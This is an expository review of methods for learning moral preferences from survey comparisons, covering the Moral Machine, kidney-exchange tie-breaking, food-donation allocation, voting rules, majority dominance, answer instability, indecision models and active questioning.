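The proofs against using pairs mostly assume that each person gives only one answer, or that nobody records who gave which answer. A survey can avoid much of the problem without asking longer questions if it records which answers came from the same person.

Suppose each person in the two populations answers two questions, "A or B?" and "B or C?". In the first population, everyone chooses B exactly once. In the second, a third of people choose B both times and another third never choose it. These answers distinguish the populations as clearly as the three-way question does, although each person reads four descriptions instead of three. Linked pairs also solve the four-option example from MoPLEx, which three-way rankings can't. Asking each person both "A or B?" and "C or D?" shows whether people who prefer A to B also tend to prefer C to D.

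With enough pairs from one person, a researcher can estimate that person's weights directly. Chidambaram and colleagues note that this takes at least as many suitably different pairs as there are weights. Collecting that many from one person is infeasible for a reward model with millions of weights, but easy for a kidney survey with five features. Boerstler and colleagues' most dedicated participants answered far more questions than this minimum, so for them the choice between pairs and triples only affects how efficiently their weights can be estimated.

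Linked pairs worked about as well as known groups in another simulation by Chidambaram and colleagues. They used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan to create 1,500 simulated people, with 32 pair answers each. Their method, which wasn't given anyone's country, predicted 71% to 77% of choices, depending on the country. Models trained on the known countries predicted 70% to 78%. One model for everyone predicted 68% to 75%, so there was little to gain from separating the groups.

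Shirali and colleagues use as few as two answers from each person to correct direct preference optimisation approximately, so that it comes closer to maximising the average score. If every type of person judges every pair, an exact method exists, but it learns only from pairs on which all the types agree. They proved that no exact direct method can learn from the other pairs. To use all the answers, a developer has to train a separate reward model for each person or type, which takes more computation.

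Information about a person's type can also replace repeated answers, if the types match the way people disagree. Researchers could record whether respondents are young or old and fit separate weights for each group. But if the disagreement is between people who see age as a sign of life expectancy and people who see its use as discrimination, each view may be as common among the young as among the old. The two sets of weights would then look alike, and each would still average the two views.

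## 2017 to 2022: moral choices learned from pairs and applied to many candidates

Researchers also fitted a separate model to each person when they tried to turn the Moral Machine, a mass survey of moral opinion, into decisions. Visitors to the Moral Machine website choose what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. A session has 13 dilemmas, and in each one the car must kill one of two groups of characters. The characters come in 20 types, such as a pregnant woman, a male athlete, a female doctor and a dog. They may be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians may be crossing legally or illegally. Some dilemmas isolate one contrast, such as old against young, while others mix the characters at random.

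*What should AI see?* (2022) reports that the Moral Machine collected more than 40 million decisions from over two million people. In the results Awad and others published in 2018, the strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

The site's creators wanted to know how people judge such cases. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the answers to make the decisions. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, and their method has four steps:

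1. Collect each person's answers about pairs.
2. Fit a weighted sum of 23 features to each person's answers, using Thurstone's Case V.
3. Average everyone's weights, feature by feature.
4. When a dilemma arises, score every option with the average weights and choose the highest.

The features are the number of characters of each type, the total number of characters, whether they are passengers, and whether they are crossing legally. An option's score depends only on these features, so the car can compare ten options as easily as two, including groups of people that no visitor judged. The 1.3 million models are averaged in advance because a car with failed brakes has no time to run each one.

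### What averaging assumes

The two respondents from the start of the report, who ranked the three kidney patients in opposite orders, show what the third step does.

| | Per dependant | Per year waiting | Per ten years of age | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One respondent | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −3 |
| The other | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Average | 1 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.5 |

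The averaged model chooses B, whom neither respondent put first. B may be a good compromise, but the choice depends on one person's points being worth the same as another's. As the previous section noted, people who answer more consistently get larger scores. If the second respondent's weights were doubled, the average scores would be 2.75, 4.25 and 4.5, and C would win, although neither respondent's order would have changed.

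Noothigattu and colleagues used a summary that matches the average scores. They would have preferred one that reproduces the average of everyone's ranking probabilities, but they found no straightforward way to calculate it.

Each person's weights are also poorly estimated. The average visitor answered about 14 questions, fewer than the number of weights, so some set of weights will usually reproduce all of a person's answers. Maximum likelihood then pushes those weights towards infinity, as it did for the respondent who chose A four times out of four. The paper says that 14 answers may be too few but describes no correction. It points to later work by Kim and others, who assumed that everyone's weights come from a common distribution. Each person's model can then also use other people's answers, and it predicts new answers better.

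### Why the voting rule stops mattering

Voting rules can give different results, as they did for the five respondents. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that with a single averaged model, almost every common voting rule would choose the alternative with the highest score, or at least put it in a tie for first place.

The proof uses a property called swap-dominance. For example, in the 105 rankings that the Plackett-Luce model predicts for weights of 4, 2 and 1, each ranking with A above B is matched with the same ranking after A and B trade places.

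| A above B | Number | A and B swapped | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | B, A, C | 24 |
| A, C, B | 20 | B, C, A | 6 |
| C, A, B | 10 | C, B, A | 5 |

The ranking with A on top is the more common one in every row. Suppose a voting rule chose B and rejected A. If we swap A and B in 16 of the 40 rankings in the first row, 14 of the 20 in the second and 5 of the 10 in the third, B only moves up and A only moves down, so a sensible rule must still choose B and reject A. But the new rankings are the old ones with the names A and B exchanged, so a rule that treats all names alike must now choose A and reject B. These requirements contradict each other, so no rule that meets both could have chosen B and rejected A.

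The argument applies to any rule that treats all alternatives alike and under which moving up in a ranking never makes an alternative do worse. Plurality, the Borda count and Copeland's rule all meet these conditions. Thurstone's Case V has the same property as the Plackett-Luce model.

But the theorem is about the rankings that the averaged model generates, and real people's rankings may not have this property. The five respondents' rankings don't, just as they didn't meet the similar condition behind ListMLE. The choice of voting rule is harmless only because averaging has replaced many people's differing preferences with those of a single voter plus random noise.

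To measure how much the averaging loses, the researchers compared the averaged model's choice with the Borda winner among the individual models on 3,000 dilemmas. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This comparison doesn't test whether the individual models describe the people accurately. The researchers say they couldn't check that, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen as a group.

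In their simulations, with ten features and 30 answers from each of 20 simulated people, the fitted models picked the right group choice from five alternatives 84.3% of the time. With 20 features, the figure fell to 74.6%. The Moral Machine has more than 20 features and fewer than half as many answers per person, although it has far more people to average over.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

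*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, uses the public's weights only to break ties. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors with each other. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, and often several sets tie. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two others have type B and donors of type A. Only one of those two can swap with the first, and the usual algorithm chooses between them arbitrarily.

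The researchers first asked 100 people what a kidney policy should and shouldn't take into account. Eighty named age as something it should consider and ten as something it shouldn't, though the question had mentioned age as an example. Health-related behaviour came next (53 for, 5 against), followed by general health (44 for, 9 against). Only 18 people named dependants, so the researchers left that characteristic out. They built eight patient profiles from the other three characteristics, asked each of the 289 respondents about all 28 pairs, and fitted a Bradley-Terry weight to each profile.

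| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Skin cancer in remission | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One a month | No | 1.000 |
| 30 | One a month | Yes | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five a day | No | 0.103 |
| 70 | One a month | No | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five a day | Yes | 0.036 |
| 70 | One a month | Yes | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five a day | No | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five a day | Yes | 0.003 |

The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring the weights, and then chooses the solution with the highest total weight among those that reach this number. It therefore never gives up a transplant to help a favoured patient. The researchers thought giving the weights a larger role would be unjustified, because they hadn't asked people to compare, say, two patients of one kind with three of another.

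In 20 simulations of five years of an exchange, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the weights. Patients of every profile had about the same chance of a match without the weights, but with them, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Nearly all of the change was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB.

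Noothigattu and colleagues objected to using these weights as measures of benefit. If nine people in ten would save the younger of two patients, it doesn't follow that saving that patient is worth nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues shared this concern. To test it, they replaced the weights with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order, and the matches hardly changed.

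The gaps between the weights can still matter in principle. A solution that saves one patient from the top profile and one from the bottom has a total weight of 1.003, while one that saves two patients from the second profile has 0.472. With the evenly spaced weights, the totals are 1.993 and 1.998, which reverses the choice. Such cases evidently had little effect in the simulations. If only the order of the profiles matters, the researchers could have asked people to rank all eight in one question.

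Their Bradley-Terry model treats all 289 respondents as one voter. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) used survey data from the same group at Duke University and a model, taken from the economics of car markets, that lets tastes differ between buyers.

### Letting the models vote

A food charity faces many more alternatives at once. 412 Food Rescue, in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and can send each donation to any of hundreds of organisations, such as food pantries. Its dispatchers each handled more than 100 donations on a busy day and often chose whichever recipient was convenient. 20% of the recipients received 70% of the donations.

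Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year building an algorithm for the charity with 23 of its staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. The features came from earlier interviews and included the distance to the recipient, local poverty and the time since it last received a donation. Participants compared pairs of recipients, and the researchers fitted a weighted sum of these features, with normal noise, to each person's answers.

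The food charity's participants could also write their own scoring rule, giving points to each feature, and answer new pairs if writing the rule had changed their minds. They then saw how the fitted model and their own rule would decide some examples, and chose the one that represented them better. Visitors to the Moral Machine never saw the models fitted to their answers. Many of the charity's participants also answered as many as 100 questions, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that the resulting models predicted about 90% of their comparisons.

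For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. A staff member sees the top-ranked recipients, with the features that make each stand out, and chooses between them. On records of past donations, the algorithm served needier recipients better than the dispatchers had, without longer journeys. Participants said they trusted the result, but they had spent months helping to build the algorithm, which probably made them more likely to trust it. The charity didn't have contact details for the families who eat the food, so the families had no models, and the researchers relied on staff of the recipient organisations to speak for them.

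Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count partly because Kahng and others had proved, in a paper published the same year, that it is robust to errors in predicted preferences. The proof treats each predicted ranking as the person's true ranking with Mallows noise added. It also shows that rules that always follow the majority in paired contests are not robust in the same way.

Suppose 55% of people rank three patients in the order A, B, C, and 45% rank them in the order B, C, A. Their models make mistakes as in the earlier Mallows example, where each pair in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability.

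| | True rankings | Predicted rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Share preferring A to B | 55% | 47% |
| Average Borda points for A | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Average Borda points for B | 1.45 | 1.19 |
| Average Borda points for C | 0.45 | 0.76 |

The errors reverse the majority between A and B because the models misorder neighbours in a ranking more often than patients who are far apart, and A and B are neighbours only for the 55% who prefer A. The Borda count keeps the same order because the errors move every patient's average towards the middle by the same proportion.

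This protection doesn't make the Borda count the right rule. It reliably chooses B in this example, even though 55% of people put A first. Its choice also depends on which other candidates are on the list. If C drops out, A wins by 55 to 45. Noothigattu and colleagues give a similar example and prove that such reversals can't happen under the Borda count when a single averaged model generates all the rankings. The food charity's system keeps people's models separate, so it preserves their disagreements better but lacks that guarantee.

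### Who gets the life jacket?

For all three systems, people judged no more than two alternatives at a time. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), on a model called Delphi, also describes a dataset of paired comparisons, in which annotators saw two everyday actions and said which was less ethical.

Mohsin, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas*, collected rankings for a dilemma in which an aeroplane is about to crash with several people on board and one life jacket left. On Mechanical Turk, 673 people ranked candidates for the jacket, each described by seven features: age, gender, health, income, dependants, the chance of surviving without the jacket, and how much the jacket would improve that chance. Each person ranked 12 sets of two candidates, four sets of three and one set of four.

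Of the five datasets they compared, only their own combined a moral subject with questions about more than two alternatives. Moral rankings weren't entirely new, though, since physicians had ranked kinds of life support in the survey described earlier.

The researchers split every ranking into all its pairs, which gives 12 + 4 × 3 + 6 = 30 comparisons per person. The rankings carry about as much information as 25 separate pair questions, by the formula for equally good alternatives. The researchers then fitted several kinds of model to each person, including a priority rule based on the most important feature on which two candidates differ. None of the models used whole rankings, so the study doesn't show whether a Plackett-Luce model would have done better.

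It does allow the test that the Moral Machine data couldn't. Each group of about 25 people shared one set of three candidates, and everyone across the groups saw the same set of four. For these 29 sets, the researchers could compare the winner of a vote using predicted rankings with the winner using people's actual rankings.

| Model | Individuals' comparisons predicted | Plurality winner predicted | Borda winner predicted |
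|---|---|---|---|
| Priority rule | 62% | 52% | 59% |
| Decision tree | 64% | 34% | 55% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 38% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 65% | 38% | 62% |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 64% | 38% | 62% |

Guessing would get half of the comparisons and about a third of the winners right. The models scored between 78% and 90% on their training answers, so they had largely overfitted to each person's 30 comparisons. Mohsin and colleagues suggest that errors cancel out when many people vote, but groups of 25 were evidently too small for that. With 29 sets, each percentage for winners also has a standard error of about nine points. Every model predicted the right winner for the set that all 673 people ranked, which is consistent with the suggestion that errors cancel out but is only one case.

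These models are much less accurate than the food charity's. The charity's participants had given more answers and knew the work, whereas the life-jacket survey took five to seven minutes and paid $0.85. It's hard to say how much each difference contributed.

### Does averaging let a majority rule?

One argument for learning moral decisions from surveys is that there are no agreed ethical principles. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that if even ethicists disagree, a machine that has to act can use an approximation built from people's opinions. They would use it only when a self-driving car can't avoid harm and the law doesn't settle what it should do, and they hope to add ethical principles that take precedence over people's opinions. Freedman and colleagues point out that kidney exchanges already give patients weights, which committees often set ad hoc. Lee and colleagues add that people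 know their own needs best, and that a policy gains legitimacy if those it governs help write it.

Noothigattu and colleagues also quote Conitzer and others, who hope that combining many people's moral views will cancel out individual mistakes. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) disputes the analogy behind such hopes, a famous contest in which the average of a crowd's guesses came very close to the weight of an ox. The paper argues that moral questions, unlike the ox's weight, have no checkable answer for the average to converge on, and that averaging preserves a prejudice if most people share it. Its example is hostility to Roma people, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe.

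*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) criticizes the averaging step itself. It finds that in a population of two groups, the minority wins less than its proportional share of disputes, and the shortfall grows as the groups' views move apart.

Suppose two thirds of people care only about a patient's age and one third only about waiting time, with equally large weights. The averaged model gives age a weight of 2/3 and waiting time 1/3. When a younger patient competes with one who has waited longer, the minority's choice wins only if the gap in waiting time is more than twice the gap in age, with both gaps measured in the units the weights apply to. If the two gaps vary independently on the same bell curve, the minority wins 30% of disputes, slightly less than its share of the population, but it would win none if its preferences were the exact opposite of the majority's.

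A simple vote on each pair of patients would also give the minority no influence, so averaging treats the minority better than majority voting does if everyone answers honestly. But the majority can cancel the minority's influence by exaggerating. If its members answer as though waiting counted against a patient, with a weight of −0.5, the average weight on waiting is 2/3 × (−0.5) + 1/3 × 1 = 0. The minority can exaggerate too, but it has fewer members. According to the 2023 paper, if this contest settles at all, the majority wins every dispute.

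One reply is to control what people can vote on. Freedman and colleagues left race out of their profiles because most of their respondents thought it an unacceptable basis for priority. They concede that subtler biases could remain. The respondents averaged 37 years old, and they may have given 70-year-olds low weights because of such a bias, or only because of the concern with life expectancy that came up in the kidney interviews.

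Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising the population with a few models instead of one, which would still represent the views of a large minority. The theorem about voting rules would no longer apply, so someone would again have to choose a voting rule. Picking one person's model at random for each dispute avoids that choice. A minority of one third then wins a third of the time, but patients with the same claims may get different decisions.

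*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) uses the case of an algorithm that assigns students to schools to argue that combining individual preferences, even with a better rule, can't by itself make the governance of an algorithm democratic. WeBuildAI partly meets this criticism by letting participants shape the features and leaving the final decision to staff, but the researchers still decided who took part.

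Researchers are still looking for alternatives to averaging. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) returns to the Moral Machine, treats each country as a voter, and examines which policies the countries would approve. A country approves a policy if it agrees with the policy on more than half of the dilemmas about which the country has a strong opinion. A small country therefore has as much say as a large one. But each country still has a single set of weights, so the method doesn't capture minority views within a country.

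## From 2020: moral answers that waver, change or are withheld

The Moral Machine, like most surveys of moral choices, asked each visitor about a given dilemma only once. Weights fitted to the answers can't show whether the person would have answered differently the next day. Boerstler and colleagues tested whether answers change by asking people about the same kidney patients repeatedly over two weeks.

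Each of their two studies had ten sessions of 60 questions. Six pairs appeared in every session (twice per session in the second study), with the sides and the order of the features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. The researchers designed three of the pairs to have an obvious answer and three to divide people. The samples were small, because the analysis needed at least 300 answers from each person. Only 19 of the 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of the 82 in the second gave that many.

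This was one of the difficult pairs in the second study:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 1 | 0 |
| Years waiting | 5 | 3 |
| Hours of work a week afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

People chose A 53% of the time. On average, each person gave their less common answer 14% of the time. The paper's abstract gives this rate as 10 to 18% for controversial pairs, but the averages in its tables range from 10 to 14%. For the obvious pairs, the rate was 1% or less. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

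These percentages make people look steadier than a simple retest would. If someone gives their less common answer 14% of the time, two of their answers will differ 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of the time. Some people never wavered and others wavered a lot, which lowers the average chance of two answers differing to about 20% for this pair. The earlier formula for lasting disagreement then gives 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. So the even split over this pair mostly reflects real differences between people, but some of it comes from individuals answering inconsistently.

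### Close calls

People wavered most between patients they seemed to value about equally. Boerstler and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry weights to each person's answers and calculated the gap between the two patients' scores in each pair. For the difficult pairs, the correlation between this gap and the steadiness of people's answers was 0.43.

The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern, so wavering is not evidence against it. Under the model, a person should choose the higher-scored patient 88% of the time if the gap is 2 points, but only 62% of the time if it is half a point. The method also produces part of the correlation, because the weights were calculated from all of a person's answers, including the ones that wavered. Keswani and colleagues later calculated the weights only from other pairs and still found that people wavered more when the gap was small.

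Carelessness doesn't explain the results well. In the second study, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. For the pair above, answers that departed from a person's usual choice also took longer (13.7 seconds against 9.1). The amount of information doesn't clearly explain the results either, since one of the obvious pairs differed on all five features and people's answers were still 99% consistent.

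### Are moral answers less steady than others?

Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study of trolley problems by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which between 8 and 20% of participants switched sides on whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save more. This figure counts people who switched, so it is more comparable to the 20% calculated above than to the 14%.

Both kidney studies asked participants about moral choices, but neither also asked them about products or their own medical treatment, so neither shows whether moral answers waver more than other answers do.

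It's premature to call moral preferences unusually unstable without a fair comparison. Retest figures from consumer or health surveys wouldn't settle the matter, because they depend so much on how close the options are. The less common answers made up 14% for one kidney pair and under 1% for another. A fair test would give the same people pairs of patients and pairs of products such as phones, with the same number of days between sessions, and would match the pairs by how evenly they divide people. But the same amount of wavering can do more harm in moral choices. Boerstler and colleagues point out that it hardly matters if someone wants a candy bar one day and fruit the next, but who gets a kidney shouldn't depend on a passing mood.

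### Random error, learning and a change of mind

A single measure of steadiness can hide very different histories. Here are three invented respondents who each answer the same question ten times:

| What is happening | Answers in order | Number of switches |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | A B A A A B A A B A | 6 |
| Learning | A B B A A B A A A A | 4, all in the first seven answers |
| A change of mind | A A A A A A A B B B | 1 |

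All three choose A seven times, so Boerstler and colleagues' measure would be 70% for each. But someone using the answers should treat the three respondents differently. For the first, all ten answers help to estimate one probability. For the second, the later answers are better evidence, and for the third, only the last three answers describe their current view.

Telling these cases apart takes a lot of data. If the three Bs fell at random among the ten answers, all three would come first or all three last in 2 of the 120 possible arrangements. One person who gives such a sequence has plausibly changed their mind, but among hundreds of people a few such sequences would appear by chance.

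Repeating a question within a session helps distinguish random error from a change of mind. Purely random error makes two answers differ as often on the same day as a week apart, while a change of mind between sessions makes them differ only across weeks. Both research groups repeated questions within sessions, but their main measures of steadiness pool these repeats with the ones from different days.

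Keswani and colleagues ran the larger study, with eight features per patient and up to five sessions of 60 comparisons. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions, about a third of those who passed the attention checks. The people who stayed may have been more conscientious than those who left. When a pair was repeated, people gave their less common answer 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often for pairs with more trade-offs.

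They also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs. The predictions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Random error at a constant rate wouldn't produce this, because models fitted a day apart would then differ as much as models fitted a week apart. So some people's preferences seem to drift, even within two weeks.

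In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues made a similar comparison, but the result is harder to interpret. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. This small gap may not mean that people agree with themselves little more than with strangers, because the 80% figure contains more estimation error. Each session's model was trained on about 60 answers, while the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions.

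The researchers also simulated respondents who always followed the same rule, and models of their sessions agreed on 89% of pairs. They took the gap between this and the 80% for real people as evidence that real people change how they decide. But the simulated respondents never wavered. If they had wavered as often as real people, agreement would have been lower than 89% even with fixed weights.

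### What instability does to prediction

Keswani and colleagues divided their participants into four groups, according to whether their answers and their fitted models were steadier than the median.

| Answers | Fitted models | People | What the models showed over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Few features at first, then fewer |
| Steady | Changing | 49 | More features at first, then fewer |
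| Wavering | Steady | 55 | Many features throughout |
| Wavering | Changing | 153 | Many features, with shifting weights |

The researchers report large changes in the last group's weights, based on a measure that rose strongly from session to session (a correlation of 0.74). But the measure adds up all the changes since the first session, so it can never fall, and it would rise even if each session's weights were scattered around the same values.

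Their prediction tests are more convincing. In three of four tests for this group, a model trained on one session made more errors the further ahead it had to predict. That could mean the group's preferences were drifting, or that tired people answered more randomly in later sessions.

A neural version of the Bradley-Terry model, fitted to each person separately, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the steadiest one. The difference was only 5 points with a GPT-2 model trained on everyone's answers together, but that model made more errors in every group. Some of these errors are unavoidable. If someone gives the less common answer 20% of the time at random, even a perfect model will be wrong about that pair 20% of the time.

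It's also unclear which answers a model should try to predict. People who used fewer features in later sessions may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide. But if they were tired and took a shortcut, their earlier answers would be better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't separate these explanations, and recommend collecting people's reasons as well. They also suggest pointing out people's inconsistencies to them. A survey could show someone their two conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by.

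### When equal treatment is an option

Steady answers can also mislead if the survey leaves out the answer people want to give. The Moral Machine made visitors choose which group a self-driving car should kill. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one characteristic at a time, and gave about half of them the option to answer that the car should treat both groups equally.

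When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when that was an option. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the forced choices would give women odds of about seven to one, or a lead of about 2 on the log-odds scale, which looks like a strong preference even though almost nobody wanted the car to take gender into account.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the Moral Machine's creators, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, object that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third didn't. They note that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the third option just as accurately. In a second study, Bigman and Gray used a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment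 fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions. Support was still 92.6% for gender, but on the lawfulness question 53.1% now preferred to save people who obeyed the law.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 dilemmas, visitors could set nine sliders to show how much each characteristic should count, with equal treatment in the middle. The 585,531 people who moved at least one slider still tended to favour humans over animals, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and pedestrians crossing legally. For gender, fitness and two other characteristics that had mattered little in the dilemmas, the most common setting was equal treatment. The only clear conflict was over social status, where people tended to save those of higher status in the dilemmas but chose equal treatment on the sliders.

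The sliders avoid the loaded wording, but each one started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier answers, which may have pulled people back towards their forced choices. The results were similar among those who moved a given slider, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

The two groups of researchers therefore agree more about gender than their dispute suggests. They differ most over age, where about 80% of people in Bigman and Gray's first study chose equal treatment but the slider responses favoured the young. An experiment could help settle this by randomly varying the wording of the equal option and the starting position of the sliders.

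### Flipping a coin

*Indecision Modeling* reports a small experiment in which 60 people had to choose which of two patients should get a kidney in each of 15 questions, while 62 others could also choose to flip a coin. The second group chose the coin in 30% of their answers, even in some cases where the patients clearly differed. When one patient had three drinks a week and the other had four, people who had to pick a patient overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most of those who could flip a coin chose to do so.

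The paper goes on to propose five rules for when people become undecided. In the simplest, they do so when the patients are close. Each possible response gets a score, and the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of its score:

choose A: score(A) − score(B)

choose B: score(B) − score(A)

flip a coin: λ

Here λ measures how readily the person chooses the coin. The respondent from the start of the report gave patients A, B and C scores of −0.5, −1.5 and −3. If λ is 1, the three exponentials for A against B are 2.72, 0.37 and 2.72, so the respondent chooses A 47% of the time, B 6% and the coin 47%.

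| Pair | Gap in scores | Chooses the higher-scored patient | Flips a coin | Chooses the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| B and C | 1.5 | 60% | 37% | 3% |
| A and C | 2.5 | 81% | 18% | 1% |

To test the rules, the researchers asked 132 people 40 questions each, fitted each rule to half of each person's answers and used it to predict the other half. They left out 26 people who never chose the coin. The last column of the table shows the probability that each model typically gave to an answer not used to fit it. Guessing among the three responses would score 0.33.

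| Model | People it predicted best | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided if the patients are close | 29 | 0.43 |
| Undecided if both are strong candidates | 22 | 0.44 |
| Undecided if the patients are far apart | 11 | 0.41 |
| Undecided if neither is a strong candidate | 8 | 0.41 |
| Undecided unless one is better on every feature | 0 | 0.39 |
| Standard logit | 5 | 0.41 |
| Random answers | 1 | 0.33 |
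| Neural network | 30 | 0.32 |

No rule suits everyone, and the differences are small. Each person's models were tested on only 20 answers, so for many people the winning rule must have won by chance. The rule based on conflict between features did worst of the five, but it is only one way to represent conflict. The next section describes Flanigan and Si's more detailed work on conflict between priorities.

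The paper also found that two of the rules predicted forced choices better than the standard logit. One rule assumes that people are undecided when the patients are close, and the other when they are far apart, yet the two did equally well, which suggests a technical explanation. Both rules count the gap between the patients twice, once for each sign, and the search kept all the weights between −1 and 1. They could therefore represent sharper preferences than the logit, which may fully explain their advantage.

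### Two older models of ties

Statisticians had models for undecided answers long before this. In 1970 Davidson added a third outcome to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the probabilities of A, B and a tie are in proportion to

w(A), w(B) and ν × √(w(A) × w(B))

This rule is the same as the one in the worked example if w is the exponential of twice a patient's score and ν is e^λ. Allowing ties doesn't change the odds of A against B, so a researcher can ignore the ties and still estimate those odds correctly.

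Rao and Kupper had proposed a different model in 1967. In theirs, a person chooses A only if A's noisy score is ahead by more than a threshold, ln θ. The probability of choosing A is then

w(A) / (w(A) + θ × w(B))

If A has a weight of 4, B has a weight of 2, and θ is 2, people choose A 50% of the time, choose B 20% of the time, and call a tie the other 30%. Among those who decide, the odds are 2.5 to one in favor of A. If everyone had to choose, the odds would fall to two to one, because the choices would include the weaker leanings of people who would otherwise have called a tie.

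The coin experiment allows a rough test of these ideas. In the group that could use the coin, 581 answers favoured the more popular patient, 74 the other, and 275 the coin. In the group without a coin, 83% of answers favoured the more popular patient. Each assumption about the coin answers implies a different figure:

| Assumption | Predicted share for the more popular patient if everyone must choose |
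|---|---|
| Ignore the coin answers, as Davidson's model implies | 89% |
| Split them evenly between the patients | 77% |
| Fit Rao and Kupper's model | 81% |
| Actual result | 83% |

The paper tests the first two assumptions and rejects both. It concludes that people can also be undecided between patients who aren't equivalent. Rao and Kupper's model comes close to the actual result, though, so people may still be undecided mainly when patients seem close, as long as they lean slightly one way. The result also casts doubt on the assumption, used in the proof on disagreement and indecision, that undecided people are equally likely to pick either option. If the two groups were alike, people who would have flipped a coin chose the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they didn't have that option. This is only a rough check because it pools 15 questions and all the participants.

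Asking people why they are undecided may work better than inferring the reason from 20 answers. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives language models several alternatives to picking one patient, including that both deserve the kidney, that neither does, that they are too similar, and that the respondent needs more information. The models rarely chose any of these, while people chose to flip a coin more often. Replacing human respondents with language models in a moral survey would therefore make the public look more decisive than it is.

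### Choosing the next question from earlier answers

A survey can estimate a person's weights from fewer questions if it uses earlier answers to choose the next pair. Computer scientists call this active learning. It tends to favour nearly even pairs because the answers to those give the most information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that an answer gives about the gap between two patients is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first. That is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 for a pair that people decide the same way nine times in ten, so the even pair gives nearly three times as much information.

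But these are also the questions on which people waver. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) used simulated respondents to test how much this matters. They compared random questions with two active methods. One picks the pair closest to a tie under the current model. The other, a Bayesian method, tracks many plausible sets of weights and picks the pair whose answer should narrow them down most.

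| What the simulated respondents did | How active questioning compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Wavered around fixed weights | The Bayesian method stayed ahead, even with a lot of noise |
| Drew slightly different weights for each question | Little or no advantage in most cases |
| Changed their weights once, with 5 features | The Bayesian method usually recovered and moved ahead |
| Changed them after 20 or 30 questions, with 10 features | Often no better, and sometimes worse |
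| Used rules or features that the model left out | The advantage shrank as the mismatch grew |

Ordinary wavering is therefore a small problem, because the model accounts for it. A change of mind is a bigger one. Active questioning uses early answers to rule out some weights, then stops asking about them. If the respondent later adopts those weights, few of the remaining questions would reveal the change. Random questions, by contrast, don't depend on earlier answers.

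The simulations gave each respondent at most 50 questions, and active methods would presumably recover with more. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving less weight to older answers, but this only helps if those answers are out of date. Mixing in some random questions throughout the survey would also be sensible. If the model's predictions for them got worse, the researcher would know that something had changed.

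### From pairs to rankings

All of these experiments used two options at a time, not counting any option to treat the two equally, and Boerstler and colleagues name rankings as a case that still needs testing. Rankings would probably look less steady than choices between two options, even if the underlying preference were the same. Suppose someone ranks patients A, B and C as the Plackett-Luce model predicts for weights of 81, 9 and 1. They would put A above B 90% of the time, and B above C 90% of the time. Two answers to "A or B?" would differ 18% of the time, two first choices from all three patients would differ 20% of the time, and two complete rankings would differ 34% of the time, because a swap anywhere in the ranking counts as a change. To compare rankings with pairs fairly, researchers should break both rankings into pairs and count how many pairs changed.

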